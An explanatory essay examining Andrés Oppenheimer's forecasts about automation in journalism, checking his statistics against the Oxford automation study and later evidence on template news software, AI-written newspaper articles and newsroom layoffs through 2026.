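# Andrés Oppenheimer on the automation of journalism and the news media

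## The book and its forecast for journalists

Andrés Oppenheimer is an Argentine-born journalist who writes a foreign affairs column for the *Miami Herald* and hosts *Oppenheimer Presenta* on CNN en Español. He shared the 1987 Pulitzer Prize with the *Herald* team that uncovered the Iran-Contra affair, the secret sale of American arms to Iran. In 2018 he published *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* (roughly, "Every man for himself!"), a book about what robots and artificial intelligence would do to jobs. Ezra E. Fitz's English translation, *The Robots Are Coming!*, came out on 30 April 2019.

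After an opening chapter on work in general, the book covers occupations one by one, including law, medicine, banking and the restaurant trade. Oppenheimer starts with his own profession, journalism, in the second chapter, "¡Infórmese quien pueda! El futuro de los periodistas" ("The future of journalists"). He writes that he put it first because it is among the professions automation has hit hardest and is the one he knows best. He was writing four years before ChatGPT, and the news-writing software he describes inserted figures into sentences that people had written in advance.

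As in his earlier books, Oppenheimer travelled to research centres, interviewed well-known people in each field and then drew his own conclusions. He started in Oxford and went on to Silicon Valley, New York, Japan, South Korea, Israel and several countries in Europe and Latin America. For the journalism chapter, he relied mostly on interviews with media and technology executives, and on what he had seen in the *Herald* newsroom and his own television studio.

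Across the wider economy, Oppenheimer expects automation to raise productivity, make goods cheaper and eventually benefit everyone. But he expects many workers to be unemployed and marginalised until governments agree on how to share the gains, a transition he calls "cruel". In an interview for Americas Quarterly's *Is Latin America Ready for the Robot Revolution?*, he said that technology has always created more jobs than it has destroyed, and that "the problem will be the short term". His publisher, Penguin Random House, describes him as a "cautious optimist" who expects work to change drastically without mass unemployment.

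### The study behind the 47%

The book opens with an estimate by Oxford researchers that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. The figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), a working paper by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne, whom Oppenheimer interviewed on his first stop. A journal version, *The future of employment*, appeared in 2016.

Frey and Osborne started from a US Labor Department database that scores occupations on the abilities they require. They picked nine scores to represent the abilities they thought would be hardest to automate, which were fine handwork in awkward spaces, creativity, and dealing with people. Then they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand, marking each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They chose only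 occupations they felt confident about.

A statistical program (a Gaussian process classifier) learned from those 70 examples how the nine scores related to the labels. It then calculated a probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the data, including the original 70, so its results could differ from the researchers' own labels. For example, Osborne told Oppenheimer that the team had labeled waiters and waitresses as safe because they thought personal contact was essential to the job, but the program calculated a 94% probability of automation.

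To test the method, the researchers trained the program on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different splits. It scored about 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. That is a good result, but it shows only that the program could reproduce the researchers' own opinions about which jobs a machine could do, not that it could predict which jobs would disappear.

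The 47% is the share of US employment in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%. Frey and Osborne called these jobs "potentially automatable" over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". They wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs would actually be automated, since that depends on wages, regulation and public acceptance as well as technology.

Oppenheimer is looser with the 47% figure. In the prologue to the English edition, he first describes it as the share of jobs "at risk" over fifteen to twenty years. A few paragraphs later, he writes that the researchers predicted 47% of current jobs "will disappear in the near future". He is also loose with the ranking. His first chapter puts truck drivers at 96%, but the study gives 79% for drivers of heavy trucks and 69% for drivers of light ones.

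For journalists the discrepancy is much bigger. Oppenheimer calls journalism "among the most threatened" professions, and his first chapter credits the Oxford ranking with showing lawyers, doctors and journalists, among others, that their jobs could disappear in whole or in part. The ranking has lawyers at 3.5% and physicians at 0.4%. These are its figures for people who work in or around a newsroom:

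| Occupation | Probability of automation | Rank out of 702 (1 = safest) |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | 5.5% | 140 |
| Broadcast news analysts | 6.7% | 151 |
| Reporters and correspondents | 11% | 177 |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 265 |
| Camera operators | 60% | 332 |
| Archivists | 76% | 415 |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 84% | 481 |

The study places reporters and editors well within its low-risk band, which runs up to 30%, but Oppenheimer never mentions this in the journalism chapter. The figures for archivists and proofreaders fit his memories of his own newsrooms, where he watched both groups shrink. The study therefore gives almost no support to a forecast about reporters, though it gives some to a forecast about related newsroom jobs.

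The 11% figure is the chance that all of a reporter's work gets automated. The study explicitly leaves out cases where a machine takes over some tasks and frees a person for others. It also assumed that creative and social work would resist computers for another decade or two, and noted that programs struggled even with conversation reduced to plain text. That last point has since been overturned by language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. The low score from 2013 is therefore weak evidence that reporters are safe now, but it is also a poor basis for calling them among the most threatened.

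### The 38% fall

Oppenheimer opens the book's second chapter by reporting that the number of journalists in the United States fell 38% in a decade, from 66,000 to 41,000. He attributes the figures to the Labor Department and says they cover reporters, correspondents and editors in newspapers, radio and television.

The arithmetic is right, but the figures seem to cover only newspaper journalists, not those in radio and television as well. In the next paragraph he quotes an analysis of US occupational statistics in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, according to which newspapers had shed about 25,000 journalists since 2005 while digital-only outlets had hired about 7,000. Newspapers alone therefore account for the entire drop from 66,000 to 41,000. If the figures did include radio and television, those newsrooms would have had no net losses, which seems less likely. Subtracting the digital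 hires leaves a net loss of about 18,000 jobs, or 27% of the starting figure.

Whether any of this was automation depends on what the word means. Automation is the use of a machine to do a task that a person used to do, and it can cover one task or a whole occupation. Augmentation is the use of software for part of a job while a person keeps the job and remains responsible for the result. Oppenheimer confuses this with augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the physical world, when he explains "augmented journalism". Technological unemployment is the loss of work because machines now do it. A reporter can also lose work because a newspaper's advertisers have moved to Google, but in that case no machine has taken over the reporting.

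By that standard, the chapter explains the 38% mostly in financial terms, and none of the following causes involves software writing stories. Readers began getting news free online. Facebook, Twitter and other platforms took the advertising and the readers' time. Digital newspapers built large audiences but could not earn enough from them to survive, partly because their readers were scattered. Oppenheimer points out that a supermarket in Brooklyn gains little from a news site's readers in South Korea. Then in 2018 Facebook demoted news in its users' feeds, which further hurt publishers who had come to depend on it for readers.

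Neither of Oppenheimer's two main newspaper examples shows software replacing reporters. *The New York Times* cut 100 newsroom positions in 2014 and offered a new round of early retirements in 2017, but he attributes its shrinking staff to the fall in print advertising. *The Washington Post*, which had gone furthest with news-writing software, announced plans in 2017 to hire about 60 journalists. He calls the *Post* one of the few papers where automation had not put journalists out of work, which implies that it had elsewhere, but he names no newspaper that replaced reporters with software. The chapter's real cases of technological unemployment involve other workers, such as the freelance translators the *Herald* stopped using for his column once Google Translate got good enough.

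Lost advertising and automation can reinforce each other as causes of newsroom job losses. The platforms that took the advertising are technology companies that place ads by algorithm, and a publisher losing income has more reason to buy software that saves on wages. Still, the two causes lead to different forecasts. If lost advertising caused the job losses, banning news-writing programs would not have prevented them, and better programs would not by themselves have sped them up.

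Readers of the book tended to miss the distinction. A column in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, *Entre un periodismo más humano e implantes a lo Black Mirror*, repeated the 38% figure to illustrate how badly automation had affected journalism. Americas Quarterly wrote that "encroaching automation" had eliminated thousands of jobs in Oppenheimer's field. Neither questioned the claim. The English edition carries endorsements from two people Oppenheimer interviewed for the book, Frey and Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, but neither endorsement mentions journalism.

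### What he predicts himself

To reach his verdict at the end of the chapter, Oppenheimer draws on a guide to "augmented journalism" from the Associated Press, the American news agency. Its central argument is that artificial intelligence is only as good as the data people give it. Suppose journalists want to find where in the world oil drilling has destroyed forests. They train a program on four places where drilling destroyed the forest and four where something else did, such as fire or logging. If the four drilling sites are all near mountains, the program may wrongly learn that oil companies only destroy forests in mountainous areas, and a person has to catch the error. The agency concluded that artificial intelligence can augment journalism but will never replace it.

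"I agree," Oppenheimer writes, adding that many journalists' jobs will go along the way.

The mountain example is a good argument for checking a program's work, but it doesn't show how many people the checking will take, and it is weak support for "never". The agency also had a stake in the matter, having used software for years to write sports and company-earnings stories. Oppenheimer was less sure of himself earlier in the chapter, where he cites the MIT researchers Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson, who argue that well-tested programs often match or beat human experts at similar decisions. He asks, without answering, how long it will be before algorithms move into political and economic analysis, his own line of work.

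His other predictions about the news business, as distinct from those he reports, are these:

- Everyone who writes will depend more on automated tools, and dictation will increasingly replace typing, although he can't see himself doing it.
- Many translators and transcribers will probably have to find other work.
- News will be more and more personalised, meaning that data about each reader will determine its selection or wording. He has "no doubt" about this one, and expects large political effects that nobody can yet foresee.
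- Television programmes will probably need fewer and fewer people to make them.
- Journalism will need data analysts, engineers and reporters who can work across text, sound and video, while its essence stays the same.

Oppenheimer puts no date on any of his predictions, which makes them hard to prove wrong. A few, such as the growing use of automated tools, were already happening when he wrote the book.

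### What his interviewees predict

The predictions with deadlines come almost entirely from other people. In the table, Heliograf is *The Washington Post*'s news-writing software.

| Interviewee | Position at the time | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudio Muruzabal | President for Latin America of SAP, a software company | Computer keyboards will disappear | 5 to 10 years |
| Jeremy Gilbert | Head of technology initiatives at *The Washington Post*, in charge of Heliograf | Articles will adapt to what each reader already knows | 1 to 2 years |
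| Jeremy Gilbert | As above | Automated election stories will be far more sophisticated | 2020 |
| Jeremy Gilbert | As above | Newsrooms will be much more automated, though gradually | 5 to 10 years |
| Matthew Caruana Galizia | Journalist and engineer at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists | An AI search tool will find connections between names in leaked documents | 2019 |
| Kinsey Wilson | Head of innovation and strategy at *The New York Times* | Text, audio and video will merge into one way of telling a story | None |
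| Joi Ito | Director of the MIT Media Lab | Television will not survive on its own | None |

Several of the interviewees ran or sold the kind of technology whose effects they were predicting. Muruzabal's company makes software. Gilbert supervised Heliograf, Wilson had been promoted to run products and technology at the *Times*, and Caruana Galizia had built the database behind the Panama Papers, the 2016 investigation into a leak from a Panamanian law firm. They were worth interviewing because they knew the tools well, but they also had reason to expect their own projects to work and to describe the effect on colleagues favourably. The main sceptic among the interviewees was John Bracken of the Knight Foundation, which funds new media, and he worried about readers being manipulated, not job losses.

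Oppenheimer saw part of the problem. His prologue asks whether companies that promise that automation will create jobs are telling "fairy tales", and in the journalism chapter he says that Gilbert, a former reporter, seemed sincere. Gilbert may well have been sincere when he said that *Post* reporters were keen to hand over their duller tasks, but Oppenheimer quotes no *Post* reporter on the subject and no one who had lost a newsroom job. He also wonders what became of the people who used to translate his column, but does not report having asked them.

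## News written by software

Oppenheimer's main evidence that machines were moving into journalism was software that turned tables of figures into short news reports. It worked for company earnings, sports results and vote counts because these figures always arrive in the same format. The book's two main examples are Wordsmith at the Associated Press (AP) and Heliograf at *The Washington Post*. Both were template systems, which follow fixed rules to fill prewritten sentences with figures from a data feed.

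### Company earnings at the Associated Press

Associated Press reporters used to write about 300 stories a quarter on the quarterly results of listed American companies. In the summer of 2014 the agency began automating this work with Wordsmith, a program from Automated Insights, and figures from Zacks Investment Research. *Automated earnings stories multiply*, an announcement by Erin Madigan White on the agency's site, put the new output at more than 3,000 stories a quarter. AP had hoped for as many as 4,400, according to Fox News' *Associated Press taps story-writing software*.

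Most of these stories did not replace reporters' work. If reporters had been writing 300 and the program wrote 3,000, about nine in ten covered results that AP had previously ignored. Poynter (2015), the journalism institute's news site, reported that AP had cut no jobs as a result, but its source was a press release from Automated Insights, which sold the software. Lou Ferrara, then AP's managing editor, later said that automation had freed around 20% of staff time.

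Philana Patterson, the AP editor who oversaw the project, told Talking Biz News that testing the program had turned up "a fair number of errors", and that mistakes became rare once the agency and its suppliers had fixed the causes. An advantage of templates is that correcting a rule once corrects every later story, but a bad rule will also spoil every story that uses it until somebody notices.

In Nieman Lab's *Droidward and Botstein can't do it all* (2019), Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies automated news at Northwestern University, gives the example of a rule that makes a program print "strong earthquake" if the magnitude is above 7 and "minor earthquake" if it is below 4.

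Diakopoulos also describes RADAR, a British news service where six journalists used templates to produce about 8,000 local stories a month. They looked for government figures broken down by area, worked out what might be newsworthy in them, and wrote a template that could produce one story for Luton and another for Bristol. One journalist then read a sample of the stories, a second traced their claims back to the original data, and an editor checked the template's logic. Local newspapers chose which stories to publish.

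### Election night at The Washington Post

*The Washington Post* built Heliograf itself and first tried it on the Rio Olympics in August 2016, producing around 300 short reports and alerts, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post's robot reporter has published 850 articles* (2017). That November the newspaper used it to cover nearly 500 races for the House of Representatives, the Senate and state governorships. Jeremy Gilbert, who ran the project, told Oppenheimer that in 2012 the staff had covered only about 15% of the congressional races.

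The system worked like this:

1. Before the election, journalists wrote sentences for each possible result. They added background paragraphs on the district's voting history and on what a win for either party would mean nationally.
2. On election night the program received vote counts from AP, selected the sentences that matched them and inserted the names and numbers.
3. When the count changed, the program selected again, so an article could go from reporting a lead to reporting a victory without anyone rewriting it.
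4. If a race turned out to be important, reporters could add to the automated text and make it a fuller story, as *A snapshot of news organisations' reporting on US election day* (2016) explains.

According to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2016), the program also checked its data during the Olympics. If a score was outside the range the developers had set as possible, the program sent an alert to a newsroom chat channel and a reporter looked into it.

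Oppenheimer's example is Iowa's fourth congressional district, where the Republican Steve King won. The figures, rules and sentences below are invented, but they show the method. Suppose the program receives these two rows of data during the evening:

| Time | LEADER | PARTY | Leader's share | Opponent's share | COUNTED | Race called? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:40 pm | Steve King | Republican | 55% | 45% | 48% | No |
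| 11:15 pm | Steve King | Republican | 58% | 42% | 93% | Yes |

A journalist has already written three rules, in which MARGIN is the difference between the two shares:

- If nobody has called the race, print "LEADER is ahead by MARGIN points in Iowa's fourth district, with COUNTED of the vote in."
- If the race is over and PARTY is Republican, print "LEADER has held Iowa's fourth district for the Republicans, winning by MARGIN points."
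- If the race is over and PARTY is Democratic, print "LEADER has taken Iowa's fourth district from the Republicans, winning by MARGIN points."

At 9:40 the article reads, "Steve King is ahead by 10 points in Iowa's fourth district, with 48% of the vote in." At 11:15 the sentence changes to "Steve King has held Iowa's fourth district for the Republicans, winning by 16 points." Somebody also had to write a sentence about a Democratic victory, but it never appears.

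### Who wrote the article?

Oppenheimer writes that robots were already producing political news at the *Post*. He cites *Wired*, which praised the Iowa article for its clarity and verve. The article's liveliest phrase described the Republicans' national result as "a stunning reversal of fortune". The same phrase appeared in Heliograf's story about a House race in California, which Dell's *Meet the Robot Reporters* quotes. Someone had evidently written it once for use in many districts, so *Wired* was really praising the newspaper's journalists.

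Oppenheimer also mistranslated the end of that sentence. Republican leaders had feared "double-digit losses", meaning ten seats or more, but in his Spanish version they feared losing over 10% of their seats. Ten per cent would have been about 25 seats, but according to PBS (2016), both parties had expected the Republicans to lose perhaps a dozen.

When Oppenheimer asked Gilbert whether the editor or the computer wrote the articles, Gilbert said the computer did. He explained that the *Post*'s editors had created the storylines and structures, and that the computer assembled them based on the data it received. The computer "wrote" the Iowa article in the sense that it chose and combined the parts on the night, without anyone deciding on that particular text, but people supplied the wording and the political judgement. CJR's *The age of the cyborg* (2016) more bluntly called this kind of software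 "little more than Mad Libs", a party game in which players fill in the blanks in a story.

Gilbert also told Oppenheimer that the *Post* would have far more sophisticated automated stories for the 2020 election. For 2018, he had planned to add stories about campaign donations and opinion polls, which would have applied the same method to new tables of figures. By 2019 the newspaper was looking at 11,250 races for 2020, down to those for mosquito commissioner, one of its engineers told Nieman Lab.

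In 2020 the *Post* had a more advanced system for following the count, a statistical model that learned from early returns in similar places to estimate where candidates might still gain votes, according to Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020). The newspaper also planned to use Heliograf to turn the analysis into audio clips. An artificial voice named Claire read election results at the start of the *Post*'s podcasts, with races that varied by the listener's location, according to WBUR's *'Live Podcasts,' And Other Election 2020 Audio Experiments* (2020).

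Gilbert was therefore about half right. The analysis was more sophisticated and the results reached people in a new form, but the main advance was in the statistics rather than the writing.

### Two kinds of mistake

A template system can report only what is in its data, and only in ways that somebody has prepared for. *Automating the News* (Diakopoulos, 2019) lists dependence on data and a lack of human flexibility among the main limits of automated writing. The earthquake rule as quoted, for example, has no words for a magnitude of 5, so a journalist must think of that case before such an earthquake happens.

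In August 2023 the newspaper chain Gannett paused its use of LedeAI, a service that turned school sports scores into reports. Gannett's *Columbus Dispatch* had published a soccer report with placeholder codes in place of the two teams' mascots. Presumably the program had no mascot names to insert and no rule for handling missing names. Readers also laughed at odd stock phrases in other reports.

A language model can write a story from notes on a council meeting, without a table or a set of prepared sentences. It can also shorten the story or rewrite it for another audience. The model will usually quote the mayor correctly if the notes include the mayor's exact words. If they don't, it may still write a quotation, because it predicts likely words and news stories usually include quotations. Researchers call false material of this kind a hallucination.

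In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. The list came from an outside supplier and attributed the invented titles to real novelists, including Isabel Allende. A freelance writer had compiled it with AI and not checked the results.

Any reader could see the error in the soccer report, but the reading list looked normal until somebody tried to find the books. Language models are harder to supervise because an editor has to check facts that look plausible. RADAR's method of tracing claims back to a dataset is also harder to use when the text did not start from one.

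### How much AI text newspapers publish

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement of how far language models have spread in American newspapers, in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. They ran each article through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text and labels it human-written, mixed or AI-generated.

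Pangram labelled 9.1% of the articles as at least partly AI-written, with 5.2% AI-generated and 3.9% mixed. It probably counts template stories like Heliograf's as human-written, since people wrote their sentences, so the figure mostly measures the use of newer technology.

Two of the co-authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, created Pangram, so its accuracy needs checking. The company reports that Pangram wrongly flags about 0.001% of human-written news articles, and an outside study found a rate of 0.08% for human-written text. Russell and colleagues also tested it on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just come out, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 news articles it flagged would be false alarms.

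GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of a sample of articles that Pangram had labelled human-written, but on only 78.4% of those it had labelled AI-generated. The researchers think the programs disagreed mostly because they treat mixed texts differently. Even if Pangram was wrong in every disagreement, and was wrong equally often across all the articles it flagged, the overall share would still be about 7%.

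Newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 had AI text in 9.3% of their articles, compared with 1.7% at larger papers. Weather was the most automated subject, as it might have been when software filled in templates, but science, technology and health also had well above-average rates.

The share was 31% for articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, compared with 8% for those in English. To test whether machine translation could explain the difference, the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran them through Pangram again. Translation usually made Pangram less likely to detect AI. Oppenheimer's column was machine-translated, and this result suggests that translation alone would not usually make his own writing look AI-generated, although the researchers tested only one translation system.

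Gilbert had told Oppenheimer that more and more articles would be hybrids of human and machine work. Of the articles Pangram flagged, 42.7% were mixed, which supports his prediction. He had also expected programs to suggest sources and story ideas, but a detector cannot identify that kind of help from the finished text. It also cannot show whether AI wrote a mixed article's first draft or only tidied up some paragraphs.

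Oppenheimer had wondered whether AI would also enter opinion writing, and it has. Russell and colleagues examined 44,803 opinion articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and found that the share containing AI text rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025, about 4.6% of the papers' opinion articles contained AI text, compared with about 0.7% of their news articles. Most of the writers whose opinion articles contained it were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. For veteran columnists, a group that includes Oppenheimer, the share was below 0.5%.

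The researchers checked 200 flagged news articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use, and two had policies that banned it.

The researchers also checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a made-up quotation, wrong statistic or incorrect date, in 41 of the first group and five of the second. The articles were from 2025, and newer models may do better. But all of them had been published, so any checking by the newspapers had missed these errors.

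### AI at the Miami Herald's owner

McClatchy, the chain that owns the *Miami Herald*, uses a language model to produce more stories from its reporters' existing work. Its "content scaling agent" runs on Anthropic's Claude, according to CJR. Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* describes how the tool produces summaries of different lengths, versions for particular audiences and scripts for short videos. For example, a reporter's story about a change in a Sacramento school district might reappear slightly changed under another headline.

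On 27 March 2026 more than 30 journalists at *The Sacramento Bee*, another McClatchy paper, wrote to management that they would withhold their bylines from these stories. The paper has about 40 journalists, according to CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026). Ariane Lange, a union officer who works on investigations, told TheWrap (*McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*) that the staff did not want readers to connect them with the tool's output. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the *Bee*'s executive editor met union leaders on 1 April and confirmed that the AI stories would not carry reporters' names.

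Other McClatchy papers handled credit differently, depending largely on their unions. The non-union *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania ran the stories with "reporting by" and the original reporter's name, along with a note about AI assistance, according to TheWrap's *'More Stories, More Inventory'*. The unionized *Miami Herald* used "produced using AI based on original work by" and the reporter's name. The *Bee* named only the editor. Gizmodo's *Newspaper Company Allegedly Puts Humans' Bylines on AI Articles* reported that Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, told employees that if a reporter's contract did not let them remove their byline, "we're going to use their name". The unions at the *Herald*, the *Bee* and *The Kansas City Star* filed grievances over the tool.

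Gilbert had predicted that reporters, more than their bosses, would decide which articles computers wrote. At McClatchy, however, the company introduced the tool, and reporters had to rely on their contracts even to keep their names off its output. Heliograf's election stories credited the newspaper's staff, news agencies and the software, but no individual reporter, whereas a McClatchy reporter's name could appear on sentences the reporter had neither written nor approved.

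McClatchy compares the tool to a word processor and says a person must review everything it produces. The company has also told journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) challenged that promise in an item about the tool's mistakes. A language model writes each new version afresh and can get a fact wrong that was right in the original, so an editor has to compare every version with the reporter's story. Rewriting a finished story should still be safer than writing one from nothing, since the facts are already there to copy.

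## Which newsroom jobs disappear and which change

McClatchy's tool rewrites stories, but the reporters who objected to it still had jobs. Oppenheimer's chapter tends to group together jobs that machines took over, jobs that lost only some of their tasks, and jobs that newspapers cut for lack of money. His evidence that jobs are disappearing is strongest for support staff and weakest for reporters.

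### Translators and transcribers

For years Oppenheimer wrote his column in English, the *Herald* sent it to a freelance translator, and he edited the Spanish version. In late 2016 some of the translators were unavailable, so someone at the paper ran a column through Google Translate. He laughed when his colleagues asked him to edit the result, because he had tried the program before and thought it was a disaster. The translation had mistakes, but correcting it took him no longer than correcting a human translator's work. Google had just rebuilt the program around artificial intelligence. Soon afterwards his editor asked him to use Google Translate instead of the freelancers.

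If correcting the machine's translation had taken Oppenheimer twice as long, the *Herald* would have saved a translator's fee by using up its columnist's time. As a native Spanish speaker, he could also check the translation himself. If he had known only English, the paper would still have had to pay someone to do it.

Frey, co-author of the 47% study, has since examined with Llanos-Paredes whether translators elsewhere lost work in the same way. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate came out as an app. Translator employment did worse in places where more people used it. Something else could explain this link, so they also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects translators' jobs only through how many people use the app. The result held. They also report in their VoxEU summary, *Lost in translation* (2025), that better machine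 translation reduced employers' demand for foreign-language skills in general. The study covers all translators, not only those at newspapers.

Translators' job losses have been slow but serious. In June 2024 Michigan Public (2024) reported that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived", even at the language-learning company Duolingo. *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a more recent Financial Times column, reports that translators' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak and that their number has fallen markedly in five years.

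The same column suggests that inferior tools often reduce demand for new work, and lower its perceived value, before they replace specialists outright. The *Herald* fits that description. It had no staff translators to dismiss for this work, but it stopped sending the columns out for translation. Several freelancers lost a client as a result, which a count of layoffs would not show. Oppenheimer's prediction that many translators would have to find other work looks sound.

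Transcription changed faster. Oppenheimer used to spend hours typing up his own interviews. In 2016 he discovered Rev, an online service that relied mostly on freelancers around the world, and the price of a transcript then fell quickly:

| Service | Year he cites | Who transcribes | Price per minute | One-hour interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev | 2016 | Mostly freelancers | 80 cents to $1 | $48 to $60 |
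| Trint | 2017 | Software | 20 cents | $12 |
| Temi | 2018 | Software | 10 cents | $6 |

The cheaper services left him to correct the text himself, but they still spared him a tedious task, and he spent the time he saved on research, more interviews or the gym. He kept his job, while the same software threatened the entire job of Rev's freelancers. Some of their paid work had existed only since reporters like him stopped doing their own typing.

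Claudio Muruzabal, the SAP executive, expected that a reporter would be able to finish an interview and tell the phone to transcribe, translate and edit it. General-purpose AI models can now do all three from one recording and one instruction. He also predicted that keyboards would disappear within five to ten years, or by about 2028 at the latest, which looks unlikely. Good dictation software makes a keyboard less necessary, but people may still prefer to type, as Oppenheimer did.

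### The empty television studio

The chapter's most complete example of machines replacing people is Oppenheimer's own studio. When his programme began, about fifteen years before the book, he recorded it with four camera operators, four camera assistants, several lighting technicians, a sound engineer and a teleprompter operator. By 2018 he was practically alone in the studio, while a director in another room moved three robotic cameras and told him through an earpiece which one to face.

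Some of this work moved to other people rather than being automated. Many presenters now control the teleprompter with a foot pedal, so they do the operator's work themselves. Oppenheimer likewise made the final corrections to the column and the transcripts himself. Cheap software often leaves a little work undone, and a more senior person does it for no extra pay.

Software can also take over a task and greatly increase how much of it gets done. Moderators at *The New York Times* used to read every reader comment and choose which ones to publish. This took so much work that many other newspapers had closed their comment sections. The *Times* gave Google its archive of comments that moderators had approved, and Google trained a program to predict their decisions. Kinsey Wilson told Oppenheimer that the share of articles open to comments rose from 10% to 80%. Much of the program's work was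 therefore new, as with the Associated Press's earnings stories. Oppenheimer does not report how many moderators the *Times* kept.

### Reporters and editors

Nicholas Diakopoulos was much less worried than Oppenheimer about reporters' jobs. Interviewed in 2019 for Digiday's *Robot attack*, he cited an estimate, without naming its source, that technology could automate only 15% of a reporter's job and 9% of an editor's. He argued that algorithms would take over tasks rather than whole jobs, since they could not negotiate with sources or push back in an interview. In his research, AI more often than not created new kinds of work, such as assembling data and writing templates. He compared template writing to using an "alien word processor", because the journalist has to put data and logic into the sentences.

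His 15% is a share of the work, unlike the Oxford study's 11% for reporters, which is the probability of automating the whole job.

Automating even a small share of the work can eliminate jobs. If software saves each of 100 reporters 15% of their time, 85 reporters can produce what 100 did before. The publisher can keep all 100 and cover more, as the Associated Press did after automating its earnings stories, or it can dismiss 15 and publish the same amount. Diakopoulos and Oppenheimer largely agree about what the software can do, but Oppenheimer is more pessimistic about what employers will do with it, and an estimate of tasks is little help in predicting that. The estimate also predates ChatGPT. Language models can draft, shorten and rewrite, so both of its figures are probably too low now, especially the one for editors.

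Newspapers do not necessarily cut the jobs that are easiest to automate. By this estimate, editors' jobs were less likely to be automated than reporters' jobs, yet *The New York Times* aimed its 2017 early retirements mainly at editors and supervisors because it wanted a higher proportion of reporters in the field.

The reporters who stayed faced new demands. At the *Herald*, Oppenheimer and his colleagues received weekly reports on how many clicks their articles got, and the paper expected reporters to increase their total visits by 10% a year, a rate that would double those visits in a little over seven years.

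### The Washington Post after 2017

Oppenheimer's main evidence that technology could save newsroom jobs was *The Washington Post*. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos bought it in 2013, when it was losing readers and advertisers, and then invested about $50 million, mostly in technology. By the time of the book, the paper had almost 700 journalists and about 80 technologists, and it was planning to hire around 60 more journalists. Its executives credited technology for the recovery, but Oppenheimer wondered how much of it was due to Donald Trump, whose rise had made people want more political news.

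On 4 February 2026 the *Post* cut a third of its entire workforce, Folkenflik (2026) reported for the American radio network NPR in *Bezos cuts one-third of Washington Post workforce*. More than 300 of its roughly 800 journalists lost their jobs, according to a *New York Times* figure cited in *Washington Post to cut one-third of all staff* (Tobitt, 2026). That would leave about 500 at most, well below the number Oppenheimer found. The newspaper had already shrunk by more than 400 people in the previous three years, according to a union statement in Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Laid Off One Third of Its Staff* (2026).

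Bauder (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the *Post* eliminated its sports section, its books coverage and several foreign bureaus. The paper also reportedly let all its staff photographers go. Robotic cameras had replaced the camera operators in Oppenheimer's studio, but nothing suggests that a machine replaced the *Post*'s photographers.

When Oppenheimer interviewed Jeremy Gilbert in 2017, Gilbert was about to expand Heliograf into sports and books. The program was to report on hundreds of high-school games and write short notes on bestsellers, freeing journalists for more ambitious work. Nine years later the *Post* closed both departments, and executive editor Matt Murray's memo to staff did not propose replacing them with software.

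Murray told staff that the paper needed "a strategic reset" to compete in the era of artificial intelligence, and his memo described AI-generated content as "drastically reshaping user experiences and expectations". But he treated AI as a change in the market, not as a way to do the departing journalists' work, and he gave more space to other problems. Visits from unpaid search results had fallen by nearly half in three years, video had not kept up with readers' habits, and the paper too often wrote "for one slice of the audience". The number of stories it published each day had also fallen substantially in five years, even though the paper had pioneered automated writing.

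The *Post* also badly needed money. *The Washington Post Just Laid Off One-Third of Its Staff* (Small, 2026) reports that it lost $100 million in 2024 and wanted to break even by the end of 2026. Tobitt writes that at least 250,000 subscribers are thought to have cancelled after the paper decided in October 2024 not to endorse a presidential candidate. Marty Baron, a former editor of the *Post*, said that decisions "from the very top" had made its business problems "infinitely worse".

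AI may have contributed to the fall in search traffic, because search engines now answer many questions themselves and so give people less reason to click on a news story. Murray's memo gives no figure for this effect. Even if AI answers caused the whole decline, the journalists would have lost their jobs much as those in Oppenheimer's account of Google and Facebook did, because a technology company kept the readers and the newspaper could no longer pay its staff.

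A clearer link between layoffs and AI came in May 2025, when Business Insider cut 21% of its staff. Barbara Peng, its chief executive, blamed the cuts on drops in traffic outside the company's control. In the same memo, she told employees that the company was going "all-in on AI", which was part of her plan for the staff who remained.

Executives' explanations for job cuts are weak evidence of whether automation caused them. Executives may blame new technology because that is more flattering than admitting bad management, while a publisher that does plan to replace reporters with software may not want to tell their union. A better test would be whether the work continues after the people leave, and at the *Post* much of it stopped.

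### Are columnists safe?

Oppenheimer thought automation could also affect his own kind of journalism. Spokespeople for technology companies said that machines would never replace political analysts or investigative reporters because machines lacked a nose for news. He countered by citing McAfee and Brynjolfsson's argument for relying less on experts.

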